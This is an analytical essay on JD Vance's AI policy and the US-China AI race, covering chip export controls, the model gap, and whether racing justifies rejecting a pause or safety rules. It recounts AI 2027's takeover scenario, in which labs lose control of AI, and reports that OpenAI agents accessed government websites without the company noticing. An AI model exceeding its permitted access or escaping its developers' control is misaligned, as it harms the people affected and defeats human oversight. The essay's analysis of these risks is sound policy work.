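American companies have had the opposite problem. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked powered buildings to put them in. A new power plant in Virginia may therefore let a company switch on chips it already owns, whereas one in Inner Mongolia adds little compute until somebody supplies more chips. So Vance has good reason to worry about America's electricity supply, but China's lead in electricity has not yet given it a lead in AI. The best-known person to argue otherwise is Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wanted permission to sell his chips to China. He told the Financial Times in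 November 2025 that China was going to win the race, partly because its energy was cheaper. His host in CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* called the claim "quite provocative".

### The gap in models is only months

China is much closer to the United States in the quality of its models than in compute. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Raschka used benchmark scores, which measure performance on set tasks better than usefulness in open-ended work. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Wang estimated that American laboratories were six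 to nine months ahead of Chinese ones.

Raschka's figure leaves out the stronger models that American companies have built but not released, so the true gap is probably wider. Measuring the gap in months can also mislead, because a three-month lag means a larger difference in capability when models improve faster.

Even so, if energy and chips decided everything, seven times the compute should produce a lead of more than a few months. The lag is short partly because following takes fewer resources than leading. Chinese developers can read published research and train their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of doing this through fraudulent accounts. Compute also limits how many customers a company can serve, which benchmark scores don't measure.

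### What happened to the Paris pledges

Vance promised in Paris that the most powerful AI systems would be American and would run on chips designed and made in America. The promise about the systems has held up well. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan. In October 2025 the two companies showed the first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from TSMC's factory in Arizona. The wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, and most of that memory came from South Korea. The Arizona factory had support from the CHIPS Act, which Vance had praised and Trump urged Congress to scrap in March 2025.

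He also promised to work with allies to keep adversaries from attaining dangerous AI capabilities. The administration's decisions on chips have gone back and forth:

- In April 2025 it required a license to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to stay within the Biden administration's limits. Sales stopped.
- In July it said it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.
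- On 8 December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, roughly six times as powerful, to "approved customers" in China, as Fortune (2025) reported. The government would take 25 percent. Rep. Amo's office, which opposed the decision, pointed out that the Justice Department had announced a case against a network smuggling Nvidia technology to China on the same day.
- In January 2026 the Commerce Department cleared the H200 exports under new security requirements, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*.
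- On 19 November 2026 a rule on remote access took effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Advanced chips now need a license if they are for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centers outside China.

The White House maintained its export controls remained strict. Its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said Blackwell chips would stay in America and each H200 would pass a security inspection before it left, Yang (2025) reported for The Epoch Times. At a hearing in February, Lutnick was asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect limits on how they used the chips, and he deferred to Trump, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026).

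David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, supported the sales because he wanted American chips to compete with Huawei's in China and keep the company from growing. Four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks was no longer sure this would work. "They're rejecting our chips", he said in Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Beijing had apparently come to see Nvidia the way Vance wanted other countries to see Huawei, though Reuters reported in January that China had approved a first batch of imports.

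Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reported that Dario Amodei thought the strategy self-defeating even for older chips, because they help Chinese developers improve their models. Vance's own emphasis on energy strengthens that objection. China has power to spare, so almost every H200 it imports adds to its compute. Huawei could not easily have replaced those imports. A speaker at a briefing by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) noted that Huawei's published plans showed its next chip performing worse than its current one, and doubted that China would make anything dramatically better than the H200 within a decade. But Huawei's chips are already useful for running models. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that they handled substantial live traffic for one of its models.

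The sales are therefore hard to reconcile with the Paris pledge, while the November rule fits it well. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, which let them use the chips without importing them. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

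Vance has said little about any of this. He came closest on All-In in July 2025, about a week after the administration reversed itself on the H20, when a host asked whether American businesses should be allowed to sell into China. He replied that "we don't want to give them our very best stuff", because Chinese firms might steal it, but that America did want to sell China other products. He named no chip, but his answer would allow the H20, and arguably the H200 too, since Nvidia had better chips by then. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the H200 decision.

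### Is there one race?

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* disputes the assumption behind all these measures, that the two countries want the same thing. It argues that a shortage of resources and Beijing's own priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete in other ways. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, and R. David Edelman of MIT discussed the two countries' differing strategies in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026).

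Beijing's published plans support the objection. In August 2025 the State Council set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, and named factories, hospitals and public services among the places to use them. It set no date for matching the best American model. China also installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The United States installed about 34,000. Vance said in Paris that AI would mainly transform the "world of atoms". By that standard, robots may matter more than having the best chatbot, and China is well ahead in installing them.

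But a country that cares mostly about factories can still lose a war to one with better models. Vance made this argument to Beck, saying he did not want Americans to arrive on a future battlefield with muskets and find the Chinese with M-16s. His example was AI that makes missiles more accurate, but guidance depends more on sensors and small onboard processors than on frontier models. Cyber operations are a better example. The owner of a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws has a chance to exploit them before anyone else knows about them, or to repair them first. Whatever Beijing's industrial plans are, Epoch's lag of six to seven months is roughly how long American defenders have before anyone can download an equally capable model.

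The Trump administration has not settled on one definition of winning either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told Axios in September 2025 that "the metric is market share", meaning how much of the world's AI runs on American technology. Colin Kahl, a Pentagon official under Biden, told a Carnegie Endowment podcast that he also worried about who supplies the world, but because Chinese models could carry the Communist Party's values. Selling Nvidia chips in China counts as progress if the contest is for market share, but it helps China if the contest is for the weapons Vance described to Beck.

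## Does the race with China justify rejecting a pause or strict safety rules?

Vance gave his best-known answer to this question in May 2025 at the American embassy in Rome. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause AI development, meaning deliberately halt or slow work on more capable AI, if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said "I don't know", because of the "arms race component". He wondered whether Americans would end up "all sort of enslaved to PRC-mediated AI" if America paused and the People's Republic of China (PRC) did not. He did not say that a pause would be a mistake or that the danger was imaginary. The quotations come from Metacast's machine-made transcript, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*.

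He also said he had read the paper by Douthat's previous guest, Daniel Kokotajlo. The paper, *AI 2027*, was published that April and describes a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and lose control of the AI they build. In one of its two endings, an American oversight committee continues development because a Chinese rival is only months behind. Neither government can control its AI, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other ending, the committee slows down long enough to build systems that people can control. Vance's reason for doubting a pause is the same one that leads to disaster in the first ending.

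Vance was fairly optimistic about jobs, but he feared that teenagers would come to prefer chatbots to people, and that "we could wake up very soon in a world where there is no cybersecurity". He thought the American government was "not equipped" to provide moral leadership on AI, and hoped Pope Leo would.

### September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down. He warned that people could lose control of AI and proposed independent oversight of how developers build their models, regulation of the whole industry, and a global agreement on rules, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. Altman wrote that safety techniques had to "stay ahead of progress in model capabilities" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*,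 2026). Leicht and Singer (2026) observed in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with the technology. That is a reason to buy time even if the most frightening predictions are wrong.

President Trump dismissed the idea the next day and later wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Vance was milder when reporters asked him about it on 14 September. He said the administration was concerned and wanted to "regulate smartly", but he felt "a little bit weird" about leading AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", which seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". He then brought up China's "long-term AI race against the United States" and said America had to "stay ahead of the curve". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) noted that he did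 not explicitly endorse a pause, though he did not explicitly rule one out either, despite headlines suggesting otherwise. Vance added that Congress and the White House should ideally agree on any rules so that the rules would last.

On 29 September, after a White House meeting with technology executives, Vance was more dismissive. He said many Americans heard "AI" and thought of Skynet, the *Terminator* system that seizes nuclear weapons and sends out killer robots, and "that's just not gonna happen". But he said careless companies could build products that hurt people. He called cyberattacks the "most obvious negative use case" of frontier models so far and said the best answer was good cyber defense. He planned to rely first on competition and existing product liability law, and said the government could "build it out from there" if they failed. He said a "massive new regulatory regime"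 might make things worse, but careful, deliberate rules "can actually make us safer". IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) does not record him mentioning China.

An AI system can act against its developer's wishes without anything like Skynet's robots, which are easy to dismiss, and that had already happened. Görgen (2026) recounted in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI had confirmed days earlier that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission without the company noticing. Vance's remark about careless companies covers such cases, but product liability was not designed for them.

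### Which reasons depend on China?

| Occasion | China | Incumbents | Free speech and bias | Harm to innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, February 2025 | A warning to buyers, separate from his case against safety rules | Large firms may want rules that protect them | AI must not become a tool for censorship | Too much regulation could kill the industry |
| Douthat, May 2025 | His only reason for doubting a pause | – | – | – |
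| 14 September 2026 | America must stay ahead | "Trojan horse" | – | – |
| 29 September 2026 | – | Developers should take responsibility instead of asking for rules | – | Careless rules could make things worse |

Vance's answer to Douthat is the only one of these statements that rests entirely on China. On 14 September he gave China as the second of two reasons, and his Paris line about hand-wringing did not depend on it. On 29 September he relied mainly on two other beliefs, that people exaggerate the danger and that existing law can deal with much of the danger that is real.

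Vance was suspicious of incumbent companies before he became vice president, and his argument about them does not depend on competition with China. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, he said that the heads of large technology companies often came to Congress to warn of terrible dangers, and he worried that rules written under pressure from them would benefit the companies rather than consumers.

But it does not fit Amodei's proposals well. A slowdown at the frontier would hurt the leading companies most and give smaller ones time to catch up, and independent oversight would put inspectors inside Amodei's company. Vance did not explain what the companies hoped to smuggle in.

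He also worries about AI concentrating wealth and power. *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) quotes him telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that if AI's wealth "all goes to some segment of people, you're going to have communism". That September, Altman gave a similar warning about a single company or person controlling an extraordinarily powerful AI. This worry helps explain why Vance likes competition as a safeguard, but competition also rewards companies for releasing models before they have finished testing them.

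Some of Vance's other worries could support regulation. According to Market Realist, he worries about companies using AI "to surveil Americans", invasions of privacy and political bias. A privacy law would address at least two of these. In June 2025, when Republicans were trying to stop states from regulating AI, he said he "could go both ways on this", according to The Information. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear what policies his thinking would lead to and quoted Nathaniel Persily of Stanford, who said no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on jobs.

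### The pause as a game

Vance's question to Douthat can be modeled as a two-by-two game in which the United States and China each choose to pause or continue. Suppose a country scores 4 points for being ahead, −4 for being behind, and 0 for being level. If either country continues, both also risk losing control of AI, which lowers each score by *D* points. The table gives the American score first and the Chinese score second.

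| Choices | Smaller danger (*D* = 2) | Larger danger (*D* = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| US pauses, China continues | −6, +2 | −10, −2 |
| US continues, China pauses | +2, −6 | −2, −10 |
| Both continue | −2, −2 | −6, −6 |

Vance is right that America does worse by pausing if China is going to continue anyway, but both countries do better by pausing together than by racing.

With the smaller danger, each country does better by continuing whatever the other does, so each is tempted to cheat on a joint pause. The pause then needs inspections that catch a cheater quickly enough for the other side to resume before it has lost much. With the larger danger, a lead is not worth the risk, so neither country wants to continue if the other has really stopped, and a pause only requires each to be confident enough that the other has.

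How confident America must be that China will pause depends on *D*. Let *q* be the probability that China actually pauses. If it does, pausing gains America *D* − 4 points compared with continuing, and if it doesn't, pausing loses 4. The expected gain is *q*(*D* − 4) − 4(1 − *q*), or *qD* − 4, so pausing is the better choice when *q* is greater than 4/*D*. America must be more than two-thirds sure when *D* is 6, but only more than 10 percent sure when *D* is 40. When *D* is below 4, even certainty that China will pause isn't enough by itself, and the agreement needs penalties.

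The countries may also disagree about the danger. If Washington thinks *D* is 6 and Beijing thinks it is 2, Beijing will continue unless it expects to be caught, and Washington will then continue too. Someone who thinks AI escapes human control only in films will put *D* near zero. America would then continue even if China stopped, so its decision would no longer depend on whether China would pause. Vance took the danger more seriously when he spoke to Douthat than he did later, on 29 September, and the China argument matters more on the earlier view.

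The game's assumption that the danger is the same whether one country continues or both do favors Vance. American companies have the most capable models, so pausing them would remove the nearest source of danger for a while. If that were worth more than 4 points, America should pause even if China did not.

Verification is difficult but may be possible. Satellites can spot a data center that draws a gigawatt but cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights during training, which inspectors could later check against the developer's account of the training. This would miss chips that a government had hidden, and it would work less well if developers learned to make better models with much less compute.

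### A three-month lead and a six-month slowdown

Suppose America is three months ahead of China in AI, and China's pace does not change. Stopping American development for six months would put America three months behind, while working at half speed for the same period would leave the two countries level.

China's pace might well change, because its laboratories depend partly on American chips and models. If it also fell by half, China would make only three months of progress:

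| | China at full pace | China at half pace |
|---|---|---|
| US stops for six months | China leads by 3 months | Level |
| US works at half pace | Level | US leads by 3 months |

The half-pace figure has some support, since Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses access to Nvidia chips abroad. But that is one company's expectation, and Washington would have to enforce the chip controls throughout the slowdown, because selling China H200s during an American pause would defeat the purpose.

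Dependence on American models works differently, because Chinese developers could keep learning from the models that already exist. They might catch up at full speed and slow down only once they had nothing better to copy. In that case China would draw level after three months and gain a six-week lead over the remaining three.

America's starting lead matters as much as its pace. If it is six months ahead, which is within the range of estimates, it could stop completely for six months and still be level with China, even if China had not slowed. A short American slowdown therefore need not give China the lead, though a three-month lead would leave little room for error. Even falling three months behind would not obviously leave Americans "enslaved", since they could resume with far more compute than China has. Vance's fear makes most sense if AI soon speeds up its own development so much that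 a small lead becomes permanent, but that is also when losing control of AI is most likely.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump was negotiating with China while Vance was warning about the race. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported plans for the talks in *US and China reportedly set to have AI talks in September*. By mid-September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Late that month, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. According to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Vance used the new name on 29 September, with the remark "as we're now calling it".

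Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI. This extends the principle President Biden and Xi agreed on in 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

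The two countries still had large differences. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Xi called for them to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes.

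None of these agreements limits how capable a model either country may build. A safety channel could still help each government learn how seriously the other takes the danger, but trust is low. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) argued that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who wanted to press on both aimed to contain China. If Beijing believes that, it will treat an American offer to pause as a trick, much as Vance treats the companies' requests for regulation.

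### Rules short of a pause

The race argument is strongest against a pause that only one country takes. It is much weaker against testing, liability and security rules, most of which cause little delay. *What Dario Wanted*, by pastormiles, recalls that Amodei had earlier called for mandatory testing by outsiders and for government power to block an unsafe release. A test before release delays customers' access to a model, but its developer can keep working on the next one. A rule requiring laboratories to protect their model weights from theft would help America keep its lead and fit what Vance promised in Paris.

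The administration has already shown that it will stop a model despite the race. In June 2026, its export controls took Anthropic's best models offline for almost three weeks. Safety may not have been the whole reason. In *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*, Kahn (2026) traced the company's troubles to its decision not to play by the new rules of Trump's Washington. But Trump boasted in September that his administration had stopped AI companies from doing bad things and would keep doing so.

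On Vance's side, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable, as long as America stayed ahead. David Sacks, who had by then left his post, feared government control more than delay. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), he said America would not win the race if it beat China but ended up with a "CCP-style social credit system". Vance himself argues that lawmakers should try familiar tools first, because a rule written in haste can do harm and is hard to remove.

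That advice is sensible for ordinary defects, because product liability gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring officials to predict every fault. But liability pays out only after the harm, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Injured people must also show who caused the harm, which is difficult when a criminal uses a downloaded model to hack a hospital. Sacks's worry applies to rules about what an AI may say, but hardly to tests of whether it can help someone build a weapon.

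The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies and Trump signed on 29 September, lets developers take responsibility, as Vance prefers. Görgen described it as a "morally binding" commitment that recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that ignores them. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

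If those commitments do not endanger America's lead, making them compulsory probably would not either, at least for companies that intend to keep them. Vance could object that a law would also cover smaller firms and be harder to change, but Congress could exempt those firms and give the law an expiry date.

Amodei has since proposed something more demanding, a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds better AI, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh's December summary of his follow-up essay. A 14-day version already applies inside Anthropic, according to the same summary. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, so Vance will need their votes for the agreement he wants between Congress and the White House.
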